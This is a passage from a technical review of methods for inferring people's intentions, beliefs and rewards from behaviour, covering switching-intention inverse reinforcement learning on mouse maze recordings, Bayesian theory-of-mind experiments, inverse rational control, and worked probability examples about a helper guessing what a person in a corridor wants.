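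Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, hand the memory to a small recurrent neural network, which reads the recording one step at a time and updates an internal summary of what it has read. At each step their model, PRISM, turns the summary into a probability fₜ(k) for each intention. The E-step then needs only one multiplication per intention, followed by rescaling:

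wₜ(k) ∝ fₜ(k) × π_k(aₜ|sₜ).

The forward–backward algorithm combines each of the K intentions at one step with each of the K at the next, which takes about nK² operations for n actions. PRISM takes about nK. With three intentions and 500 actions, that is about 4,500 operations versus 1,500, a small difference for a computer. In the maze, PRISM's E-step took 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second round, and refitting the rewards took nearly all the rest. On a larger set of robot recordings, the E-step took about half of each round, so the speed-up matters more there.

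For speed, PRISM's E-step treats the intentions at different steps as independent once the network has produced their probabilities, so a later action cannot change the weight given to an earlier intention. In the last section, a second move left lowered the probability that the kit was the goal at step three from 0.56 to 0.31. PRISM's recurrent version cannot make this correction because it has no backward pass. Training can only improve the network's first estimate at such steps.

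Sheng and colleagues tested what the network's memory can add by giving the simulated agent a hidden frustration counter, c. The agent again crosses a 5 × 5 grid, but now each barrier it hits adds one to c. Its chance of switching is 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. An agent that has hit one barrier switches with probability 0.15, and one that has hit four with probability 0.6, so the next intention depends on more than the current one. Across 1,024 generated walks, the probability PRISM assigned to the agent having given up rose sharply after repeated barriers. PRISM predicted held-out walks best, with the Markov chain close behind.

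PRISM recovered the rewards most accurately for only one of the two intentions, giving up. Its error there, measured as expected value difference, was 5.60, against 6.12 for the Markov chain and 6.74 for a model with only one reward. For the intention of reaching the goal, the single-reward model had the lowest error, at 2.06, against 2.40 for PRISM and 2.51 for the Markov chain. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions.

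Whether rewards drift or jump may depend on the behaviour. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a framework that allows both. They found that mice catching crickets switched between a few objectives during a hunt, while the rewards of mice learning a maze with cues changed as they learned.

### Ten mice in a maze

The papers on dynamic IRL, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, SWIRL and PRISM all used the same recordings, from Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Ten thirsty mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching maze with 127 nodes. One end node held a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice, which had not been deprived of water, did the same.

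Using a model with two intentions, Zhu and colleagues found that one led the thirsty mice straight to the water and the other led them back to the entrance. The first dominated early in the recordings and the second later. For the mice that were not thirsty, the water-seeking intention was replaced by one that kept them wandering through the maze. This comparison is better evidence about the rewards than a good fit would be, because the experimenters had changed what the mice wanted and the recovered intentions changed as one would expect.

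Zhu and colleagues used short, similar stretches of movement (about 20 steps, according to Ke and colleagues). Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each and fitted their model to 80 per cent of them. They found three intentions, which they called water, home and explore. The explore intention matters because Rosenberg and colleagues had found that the animals spent 90 per cent of their time in the maze exploring. Under this intention, the reward also reflected the 90-second rule. A mouse already at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while one that arrived from elsewhere got 0.7. Versions of the model without this memory of where the mouse had just been switched rapidly back and forth between intentions, and some of their "water" segments never reached the water.

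Sheng and colleagues found the same three intentions in the same 238 trajectories. On trajectories held out from training, PRISM's log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with a memory of two states. If these scores are natural logarithms averaged over steps, they correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the action the mouse took.

This comparison may not be like-for-like, for two reasons. First, in the maze, PRISM's network receives the mouse's action at each step as part of its input. If the score uses the network's output for that same step, it does not measure a true forecast, because the action to be predicted has already influenced the choice of intention. SWIRL's score comes from the forward pass, which predicts each action from what came before. Second, Sheng and colleagues did not include the versions of SWIRL with a memory of three or four states,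 which Ke and colleagues had found to score higher.

### How many intentions?

None of these versions of EM chooses K, and a larger K nearly always fits better. Even an intention that corresponds to nothing in the person's mind can absorb some odd actions. The usual safeguard is to score the model on recordings it was not fitted to, but this may not set a limit either. For PRISM in the maze, the held-out log-likelihood rose with every added intention:

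| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three because, they said, the gains level off from the fourth, the task has two explicit events (drinking and going home) with exploration as the remainder, and Ke and colleagues had used three. The gains do get smaller from the fourth on, but they continue.

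Zhu and colleagues chose the number of intentions using the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty from the fit for every adjustable number in the model. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and an added intention must improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. In the maze, this favoured two intentions. Ke and colleagues tried two to five intentions for the same ten mice and found that three fitted best. The results differ partly because the two groups prepared the recordings differently.

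In a second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters switched the rewarded spout once a mouse was choosing well. Either two or three intentions met the criterion, and the researchers chose three because that made more biological sense. Under "exploitation", the mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and it chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. Under "exploration", it switched spouts whether or not it had just received water, and chose correctly 56 per cent of the time. Under "disengaged", it stayed after receiving water but chose more or less at random after receiving none.

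The last of these may not be a separate goal. A mouse that still wants water but pays less attention would behave in much the same way. These models give every intention the same level of noise, so they can only represent a lapse in attention as a new reward function. Likewise, when a tired colleague makes more mistakes while pursuing the same goal, the models can infer a new one.

### Why good prediction is not enough

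A high score on held-out behaviour shows that the rewards and the switching rule predict well together, but not that either is right, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour (a later section covers this in full). The switching rule adds to the ambiguity, since a wrong reward can still fit the behaviour if the model switches goals at convenient moments. In Ke and colleagues' simulation, the version whose reward had no memory found the right segments but still got the reward wrong. In a preliminary experiment, Sheng and colleagues gave PRISM explicit switching probabilities, which would let it run in real time. It predicted about as well as before, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

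The held-out trajectories also come from the same maze as the training data, so a model that had only memorised what mice do at each node could score well on them. A harder test would be to block a passage and check whether a planner given the recovered rewards predicts the detours.

In simulations, researchers can check the recovered rewards directly because they wrote the true ones. For real animals, some researchers compare the recovered rewards with dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals related to reward. Ke and colleagues fitted SWIRL to the behaviour of mice whose dopamine levels were recorded as they wandered in an empty arena. The states were short pieces of behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming, and each action was a move to the next piece. For two of the five intentions, the recovered rewards had correlations with dopamine of 0.40 and 0.48, which Ke and colleagues singled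 out as relatively high. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which estimates a spread of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number, reports a correlation of about 0.3 on data from the same experiment.

These correlations are independent evidence that the recovered rewards reflect something in the animal, but they are modest. A correlation of 0.48 means that the rewards account for about 23 per cent of the variation in the dopamine signal, and this is the higher of the correlations for two intentions selected from five. Dopamine is related to reward but is not a direct measure of it, so a low correlation would not prove the rewards wrong.

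### From mice to people

PRISM's test on BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, is the closest these methods come to modeling people. Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups, used as states, and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into segments, which Sheng and colleagues named approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle. The boundaries between segments were similar across different objects and rooms.

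These segments describe what the arm is doing more than what the operator wants. Someone who grasps a cup may want to wash it or drink from it, and a helper would need to know which. Sheng and colleagues had no record of the operators' actual intentions to compare with the inferred ones. Prediction kept improving as the number of intentions increased to six, but the researchers chose four because the extra ones covered brief gripper adjustments that the researchers could not name.

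Sorting images into groups also discards the fine detail of a movement. The methods need a finite list of states because their planners compute a value for each one. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) applies a related model to continuous movement, but the step that recovers the reward is tractable only for discrete states, so the paper checks recovered rewards only in that setting.

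A helper would most naturally use EM to learn from recordings before working with the person. The rewards and switching probabilities learned by hierarchical inverse Q-learning or SWIRL can be used directly in the filter from the last section. The difficulty is getting enough data. The mouse recordings contain 119,000 steps from ten animals in one unchanging maze, and few workplaces have anything similar for one employee. Pooling recordings from many people helps only if they share the same few reward functions. Methods discussed later, which learn one reward for each type of co-worker, also make this assumption.

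*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) studies teams directly. In its running example, Alice and Rob have to carry several boxes to a flag together as quickly as possible. Their positions are visible, but the targets they have in mind are hidden. Alice may head for the box at the top left while Rob heads for the one at the bottom left. Either may switch targets after seeing what the other does, or keep going.

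Seo and Unhelkar's method learns how each member acts, given the visible situation and the target the member has in mind. The training data include positions throughout, but the hidden targets are labelled for only part of the data, and the method uses both the labelled and unlabelled parts. The labels help with the naming problem because a labelled target already has a meaning, such as "the box at the top left", while a researcher has to interpret an intention found by EM alone.

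The method recovers policies rather than rewards. Recovering a reward from teamwork requires an assumption about how well each member plans around the others. A common choice is to assume a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Seo and Unhelkar reject this assumption because two people with different boxes in mind are not in equilibrium. A policy can describe how such a pair acts without explaining why, but like any copied behaviour, it applies only to situations like those in the recordings.

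Knowing that two teammates have different targets may be enough for coaching. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) cites several related papers by Seo, Unhelkar and colleagues, including one on an AI coach that infers whether members of a healthcare team understand their task the same way.

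## Inferring what the person believes along with what they want

A person who walks to an empty shelf probably wants something they expected to find there. The methods in the last two sections cannot produce this inference because they compute each action's probability from the actual state of the world.

The remedy is to treat the person's belief as hidden too. The observer then has to infer belief and reward together, because different combinations of the two can explain the same action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed, but needed a book so badly that a slim chance was worth the walk. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to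 use the night drop box.

### A person who looks before choosing

Bayesian theory of mind describes the person as a POMDP planner. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a version in which the person sees whatever is in their line of sight, updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and then chooses an action that serves their desires given that belief. The observer uses a model of all three processes to infer the person's beliefs and desires from their actions.

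Take a single action a. Let s be the situation, o what the person sees in it, b₀ and b₁ the person's belief before and after seeing it, and R the person's reward function. The observer's belief about everything hidden is then

P(b₀, b₁, o, R, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s).

The last factor is the observer's prior over the person's initial belief b₀, their reward R and the situation s. P(o | s) is the probability that the person sees o from where they stand, which depends on walls and distance. P(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how seeing o changes the person's belief. P(a | b₁, R) is the Boltzmann choice rule, except that the action values now depend on the person's belief instead of the true state. When the observer can see the whole situation, s is known and the observer only has to infer what the person believes and wants.

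For a longer walk, the observer applies these factors at every step, and the person's belief after one step becomes their belief before the next. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compare the computation to the forward–backward algorithm for hidden Markov models, and the observer does use later steps to revise their view of what the person believed at the start. The hidden quantity that changes is the person's belief, which changes when they see something new, whereas the goals in the earlier sections switched by chance. The reward function stays fixed for the whole episode.

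This inference requires a lot of planning. In the 2011 version, each of three possible lunches could have one of seven values to the person, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 reward functions. For each one, the observer needs an approximate POMDP solution that covers the range of beliefs the person might hold.

### The missing truck

A hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots and three food trucks that sometimes visit, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

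Walking past the Korean truck meant extra steps, so he must have had some hope of finding something better. How much hope he needed depends on how much he wanted the other food. Suppose, for illustration, that Korean food is worth 6 to him when he reaches the Korean truck. Walking on to the far spot subtracts 2, and going there and back subtracts 4. If Mexican food is worth 10 and he thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability p, going to look is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 6 only if p is above two thirds. If Mexican food is worth 20 to him, p only has to be above one quarter. An observer who sees only the detour therefore can't tell whether he was confident or just very keen.

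At that point he might also have been hoping for the Lebanese truck. He turns back when he sees it, which shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, so only hope of finding the Mexican truck can explain why he passed the Korean one. The 16 people whom Baker and colleagues asked agreed. They rated his liking for Mexican food highest, then Korean, then Lebanese, and judged that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The full model gave the same pattern, inferring that his favourite truck was one that appears nowhere in the scene and that he had falsely believed it was probably there.

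Small changes to the story change the inference in sensible ways. If the far spot is empty when the student looks, his return to the Korean truck no longer reveals which of the other two trucks he was hoping to find. If he goes straight to the Korean truck, he never checks the far spot, so the observer learns much less about what he believed was there.

The model gives a person no separate desire for information, but the person may still go somewhere just to look, like the colleague checking the coffee machine. Baker and colleagues point out that if the wall had a window closer than the corner, the model would in some cases predict that the student goes to the window first, although nobody can eat there. An observer that treated every stopping place as a destination would misread this detour. The difference between going to look and going to fetch matters to a helper, because someone who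 only wants to look can be told the answer.

### How well the model matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. TrueBelief assumes the person knows where every truck is. NoCost allows for false beliefs but assigns no penalty to each step. MotionHeuristic maps cues such as movement towards a truck directly onto ratings, without modelling the mind, using weights fitted to the participants' own answers.

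In Experiment 1, participants watched animations like the one described above and used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and what he initially believed was in the far spot. The researchers made 78 scenarios by varying the buildings, trucks, starting point and path, and analysed the 73 in which the path made sense for a rational person. The 2011 paper also describes 78 scenarios and 17 participants, one of whom misunderstood the instructions, so the two papers very probably report the same experiment.

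In Experiment 2, the participants did not know which food cart was where either. They watched a person search three hallways for the carts, and knew that the person liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 176. Each participant rated how likely six possible arrangements of the carts were in each of 19 scenarios.

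In one of these, the person sees the cart to the north, goes west to look, and returns north to eat without checking the east. If A could still be in the east, the person would have gone on to look for it. So A must be in one of the two places they saw, and closed. Since they ate in the north, A is in the west. The cart in the north must be B, because a person who had found only C would have tried the east in case B was open. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which the model also inferred.

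The table gives the cross-validated correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings.

| Model | Experiment 1: desires | Experiment 1: beliefs | Experiment 2: places of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief fails on beliefs because it cannot represent a false one. It also does worse on desires, which matters more for goal inference because it shows that ignoring what a person believes makes inferences about what they want less accurate. NoCost fails because it leaves out the effort of walking, so a detour is hardly evidence that the student expected to find anything.

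MotionHeuristic comes closer to the full model, and its predictions about beliefs correlate equally well with the participants' ratings. Baker and colleagues reply that these predictions fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, and that MotionHeuristic needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second. The full model carries over between the experiments without new weights, which is a better argument for it than the correlations on beliefs.

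The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and returns". The 0.91 correlation for desires comes almost entirely from differences between these types, so it is weaker evidence for the model than 73 separate cases would be. Within a type, participants' ratings of desire hardly varied, and the model's predictions had almost no correlation with the variation there was (0.07). For beliefs, the model also predicted some of the variation within types, with a partial correlation of 0.28.

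As in the 2009 maze experiments, these figures measure agreement with human onlookers. They can't show whether the inferred desires were correct, because the animated characters had no real desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that such inferences may often be correct when people walk towards food, because people plan short walks well, but that onlookers may also expect good planning in settings where people plan poorly. The next section discusses this problem.

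### A mistaken person in the corridor

The corridor example shows how much certainty the observer loses when the person might be wrong about where things are. The kit is at the right end and the toolbox at the left, and the person's goal now stays fixed. The observer starts with equal priors on the two goals. It assigns a probability of 0.9 that the person knows where each object is, and 0.1 that they have the two locations swapped. The person can't discover a mistake along the way. As before, they step towards the end they are heading for with probability 0.8.

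| Person wants | Person's belief | Prior | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit | Correct | 0.45 | Right |
| Kit | Reversed | 0.05 | Left |
| Toolbox | Correct | 0.45 | Left |
| Toolbox | Reversed | 0.05 | Right |

A step right has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the person wants the kit and 0.26 if they want the toolbox. With equal priors, one step right raises the probability that they want the kit to 0.74, compared with 0.80 if they were certain to know the layout. A second step right raises it to 0.85 and a third to 0.89.

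After that it barely moves. A person who wants the kit and knows the layout walks exactly like a person who wants the toolbox and has the ends reversed, so no step can alter the odds between them, which started at 0.45 to 0.05. Let h be the observer's probability that the person is heading for the right end. Then

P(kit | steps) = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h.

Steps to the right push h towards 1 and P(kit) towards 0.9, but P(kit) never exceeds 0.9. An observer that ignored the possibility of a mistake would put P(kit) at 0.999 after five steps. The probability that the person knows the layout stays at exactly 0.9 throughout the walk.

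This last fact depends on the equal priors. Suppose the person has just cut a finger, and the observer starts out 95 per cent sure that they want the kit. If they walk all the way to the left, there are two possible explanations. They want the kit and have the ends reversed (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095), or they want the toolbox and know where it is (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). The probability that they are mistaken rises from 0.10 to 0.68. A helper could then help by telling them that the kit is at the other end, while an observer that assumed they knew where everything was would conclude that they wanted the toolbox.

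To get above 0.9 with equal priors, the observer needs evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of people who walk right. Where the person looks is one source. Suppose that near the right end they can see what is on the shelf, and would notice it nine times out of ten. Someone who had expected the toolbox would then turn round. If the person keeps going for long enough to rule out stray steps, they could be mistaken only if they were the one in ten who failed to notice, so the odds for the kit rise from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1, a probability of 0.99. The observer has to know what the person can see from there, which is the factor P(o | s) in the full model.

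The person's action on arrival is stronger evidence, but it comes later. If people pick up the thing they came for 19 times in 20, and the wrong thing once in 20, then seeing the person take the kit raises the odds that they wanted it to 171 to 1. If they leave it, the toolbox becomes the more likely goal. In either case, a helper has by then missed the chance to fetch anything. Speech can come earlier and give more information. Someone who asks "is the toolbox down there?" reveals both their goal and their doubt about the layout.

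### Fitting the person's picture of the world

So far the observer has needed only a short list of the person's possible beliefs. If it knows the person's starting belief, sees everything they see, and knows how they think the world works, it can even compute their belief at every step with the update rule from the first section, and then only has to estimate the reward. Choi and Kim's *Inverse reinforcement learning in partially observable environments* (2011) extended IRL to POMDPs. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow list it among the methods that assume known dynamics in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018).

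That assumption is strong. People can be wrong about how often a printer jams or how quickly a trolley stops, and such errors affect every plan they make. Inverse rational control estimates the person's assumed dynamics and their reward function together. It separates the parameters φ that govern the real world from the parameters θ that describe the person's assumptions and rewards. The person chooses well according to θ, but those choices can be bad under φ if their assumptions are wrong.

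Wu and colleagues fit θ with expectation-maximization (EM), as in the last section, but the hidden state is now the person's belief instead of an intention. They divide the possible beliefs into finitely many bins. The E-step estimates which bin the belief was in at each moment, and the M-step adjusts θ to make the changes in belief and the chosen actions more probable.

The test was a foraging task with two boxes. Food appeared in each box and disappeared again at random, and a coloured light on the box gave an unreliable hint about whether food was there. The simulated agent received a reward of 1 for food, but lost 0.3 each time it pressed a button to open a box and 0.2 for each leg of a journey. It could also rest halfway for a small reward. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. It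 had similar misconceptions about the second box and about how reliable the colours were.

From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the method recovered the agent's assumptions and costs approximately, and its estimates of the agent's beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, which by itself would make it press the button more. A higher estimated cost of pressing offset this, so the errors about belief and reward together barely worsened the fit. When Wu and colleagues ran the fitted agent, it chose actions about as often as the original and waited about as long between them. They attribute the discrepancy in the estimates to limited data and expect more data to reduce it. A later section covers cases where even unlimited data would not reduce such errors.

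*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) is a longer treatment that adds simulated brain activity. The observer first infers the agent's beliefs from its behaviour and then looks for them in the neural data. The method recovered the agent's internal model and reward function, again for simulated agents in a foraging task.

In the two-box test of 2018, the observer saw every colour the agent saw. Real perception adds noise inside the nervous system, and no outsider can record that noise. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, therefore treat what the agent perceives as hidden too, and average over sampled possibilities. They also train a single neural network to act well for any θ it receives as input, so they don't have to replan for every guess at θ. Their agent had to reach a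 "firefly" that blinked once and vanished, judging its own movement only from the passing texture of the ground. The parameters estimated from 500 such trials closely matched the true ones.

This agent was simulated too, so none of these results come from real animals or people. Every simulated agent also belonged to the family of models that the researchers then fitted to it. The tests show that the computation works and that a realistic amount of data can be enough. They don't show whether anyone's mistakes take this form, which would require studying people.

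### Mistaken physics and known tasks

In the corridor example, the observer could not tell a mistaken person from one with a different goal because it knew neither the person's goal nor their belief. If it had asked the person to fetch the kit, it would have known the goal, and three steps to the left would have raised the probability that the person had the ends reversed from 0.10 to 0.88. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) similarly first learn a user's beliefs about dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then use those beliefs to infer what the user wants in new tasks.

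Reddy and colleagues start from the equation for action values in the first section, but replace the maximum with a smoothed one. Standard IRL takes the transition probabilities T as known and estimates the rewards R, whereas they take R as known and look for the T that makes the observed actions likely. They cannot learn this T from what happens after each action, because a mistaken user expected something else. The only evidence of what the user expected is the action they chose.

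A single task is not enough to infer a user's beliefs. If the user always heads for the same target, a model in which every action leads straight to that target fits the data perfectly, whatever the user really believes. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain the user's actions toward all of them, which rules out such models. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the user's imagined outcomes to those that some action could really produce. In simulations, more training tasks made the learned beliefs more accurate, and the restriction helped when the user's beliefs were not too far from the truth.

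Reddy and colleagues then tested reward learning on simulated users in a grid world. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood the dynamics, failed to learn their rewards, but the same algorithm succeeded when given the learned beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They say their own algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but in practice the lack of known rewards usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

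The study with people tested assistance, not reward learning. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, they crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was in the game. The dynamics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game. The helper used these dynamics to infer where each control press was meant to take the craft, then fired whichever thruster would take it there under the game's real physics, without needing the landing site as an input.

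With this help, participants succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between controls more often, at 84 actions per minute instead of 18, and the craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average.

These results are good evidence that the fitted dynamics are useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed them. A player who understands the game but reacts slowly might also press the controls as if the game ran at a lower speed. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full one is too much work. The distinction hardly matters for steadying a spacecraft, but a helper meant to correct a user's misunderstanding would need to know whether the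 user had one.

The method also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change, which is more realistic for someone who has practised and still finds the controls awkward than for a beginner. The fitted models were small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need stronger safeguards against fitting the wrong beliefs.

### People who forget

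A belief can also start out right and later become wrong. Someone who looked in the cupboard ten minutes ago and checks it again may have forgotten what they saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model such a person as a planner who, at every step, forgets each remembered sighting of an important object with probability θ. The planner then forms a belief from the remaining observations and acts as well as it can on that belief, having learned to account for its forgetting when planning.

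The test used a small T-shaped maze. The user starts in a hallway, can step down into a room to see an object, and must then go to whichever arm of the T holds the matching one. With θ = 0, the simulated user looks once and goes directly to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, a user who looks once still remembers the object after three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, and staying for a second look before setting out raises this to 0.32. Users at this setting learned to take extra looks. At 0.7, they often walked most of the way, forgot, and went back to check. An observer without a model of memory would mistake this return trip for a change of goal. At 1.0, users skipped the room and guessed.

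The update rule used so far fails when the person can forget. Losing a memory changes the person's belief retroactively, so the observer cannot compute the new belief from the previous one and must recompute it from the whole remembered history. The number of possible histories soon becomes too large to enumerate, so Zhu, Katt and Kaski use two nested sets of particles. The outer set contains candidate values of θ, and each candidate has an inner set of possible contents of the person's memory. A candidate gains weight when its simulated memories make the observed action likely.

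After 100 steps, the estimate of θ was off by less than 0.01 on average across eleven true values between 0 and 1, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. Different memories can still produce similar walks. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the estimate remained uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while. When the users acted very randomly, the estimates converged more slowly and ended up less accurate.

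Zhu, Katt and Kaski also trained an assistant that could remind the user of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them which way to go. It did not intervene with users who had good memories, and it gave reminders to moderately forgetful users. For users who would forget a reminder at once, it relied more on directions.

All of these users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the observer assumed. The observer was also given the maze and the user's aim, so it inferred memory and belief but not reward. In an office, it would have to infer belief and goal together, because a colleague who goes back to the cupboard may have forgotten what is in it or may now want something else.

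### When the observer cannot see everything

The observer may know less than the person does. In Experiment 2 with the food carts, participants used the person's movements to learn about places they could not see. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a simple way to do this when the person knows the environment perfectly. The observer lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, and weights each one by its prior probability. After each action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that combination, then simulates what happens next. Combinations that would have made the person act differently lose weight.

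The limit of 0.9 also applies here in the corridor example. Suppose the person certainly knows where the kit is, but the observer is only 90 per cent sure that its own map has the ends the right way round. A walk to the right then fits wanting the kit if the map is correct, or wanting the toolbox if it is wrong. The calculation is the same as before, so watching more steps does not help. This time, though, the observer can get past the limit by checking the shelf.

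When the observer cannot see the person, it has to add up the probabilities of everything they could have done while hidden. Suppose the person in the corridor passes behind a screen for two steps, and the observer knows the layout and knows that the person does too. If they reappear two squares to the right, they must have stepped right twice, and the observer has lost no information. If they reappear where they started, they took one step each way, which is equally likely under both goals and so is no evidence for either. In a room with several routes, the observer can lose more information. The dot in the 2009 mazes revealed its goal by not using a gap in the wall, and an observer that could not see that part of the route would have missed this evidence.

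Errors in the observer's sensing cause less trouble than errors in the person's beliefs. Suppose everyone knows the layout, but the observer's camera reports the wrong direction for one step in ten. A reported step right then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the person wants the kit, so the first report gives the same 0.74 as the first step of a possibly mistaken person. But the camera's errors are independent from step to step, so they average out, and after five reports of a step right the observer is 99.5 per cent sure of the kit. A person who has the ends reversed makes the same error at every step, so watching them for longer does not correct for it.

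## The assumption that people choose roughly well

Most of the methods so far treat people's mistakes like those of the camera in the last example, as independent from one step to the next, by assuming Boltzmann choice. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People mostly choose better actions over worse ones.
2. When they don't, their departures behave like noise. They are scattered and unrelated to one another, and costly ones are rarer than cheap ones.
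3. Boltzmann choice with a suitable β is therefore a good enough likelihood for inferring what people want.

People usually choose well when they cross a room to fetch something, and a single number, β, allows for their lapses. People also seem to make a similar assumption about each other. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people online to play a treasure hunt. On each turn, a player could either move or, for a smaller penalty, watch a computer-controlled character that knew where the useful objects were. A model player inferred the character's goal using Boltzmann choice and watched only while the information was worth the penalty. Across the different maps, its watching times correlated with people's at 0.83. The watching times of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.80, so there was little room for a better fit.

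People watched slightly longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues suggest people may have been allowing for the chance that the character's last step was a mistake. Like the maze experiments, the study shows what people expect of others, not whether real mistakes are like noise.

### Mistakes that repeat

A habit leads a person to make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random errors would not lead to a cigarette every day, so a Boltzmann observer, which treats mistakes as random, has to infer that this person prefers smoking to not smoking. It would predict tomorrow's behaviour very well but be wrong about what the person values.

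Procrastination and bad planning also make goals hard to infer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. An observer that expects both underestimates and overestimates can't tell this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

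Other people look only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a person with a short planning horizon in a grid world. The person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the person compared the two, and infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one. Watching for longer makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer, because the person keeps making the same mistake.

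### Two faults in the formula

An observer that multiplies the probabilities of successive actions treats each action as a separate decision. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2024), in *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making*, state the assumption that a person's behaviour depends only on their current state and intention, not on what they did before. But if someone misreads a sign and carries out the resulting plan, the observer counts their one error several times.

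Suppose a person in the corridor wants the first-aid kit at the right end, misreads a sign, and takes three steps left. An observer thinks the kit and the toolbox at the left end are equally likely goals at first, and assumes that the goal stays fixed and that each step independently has a 0.8 chance of being towards it. The three steps have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008 if the goal is the kit and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is the toolbox, so the observer becomes 98 per cent sure of the toolbox. But if all three steps followed from a single decision that people get wrong one time in five, they are only as much evidence as one step, and the observer should be only 80 per cent sure.

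The formula's results also depend on how the observer divides behaviour into actions. Suppose a programmer lists the step right twice, once for starting with the left foot and once for starting with the right foot. At a β of 0.69, a step towards the goal has four times the weight of a step away from it. If the goal is the kit, each version of the step right has a weight of 4 and the step left has a weight of 1, so the probability of a step right rises from 0.80 to 0.89. If the goal is the toolbox, it rises from 0.20 to 0.33. A step right now multiplies the odds for the kit by 2.7 instead of 4, and a step left multiplies the odds for the toolbox by 6.

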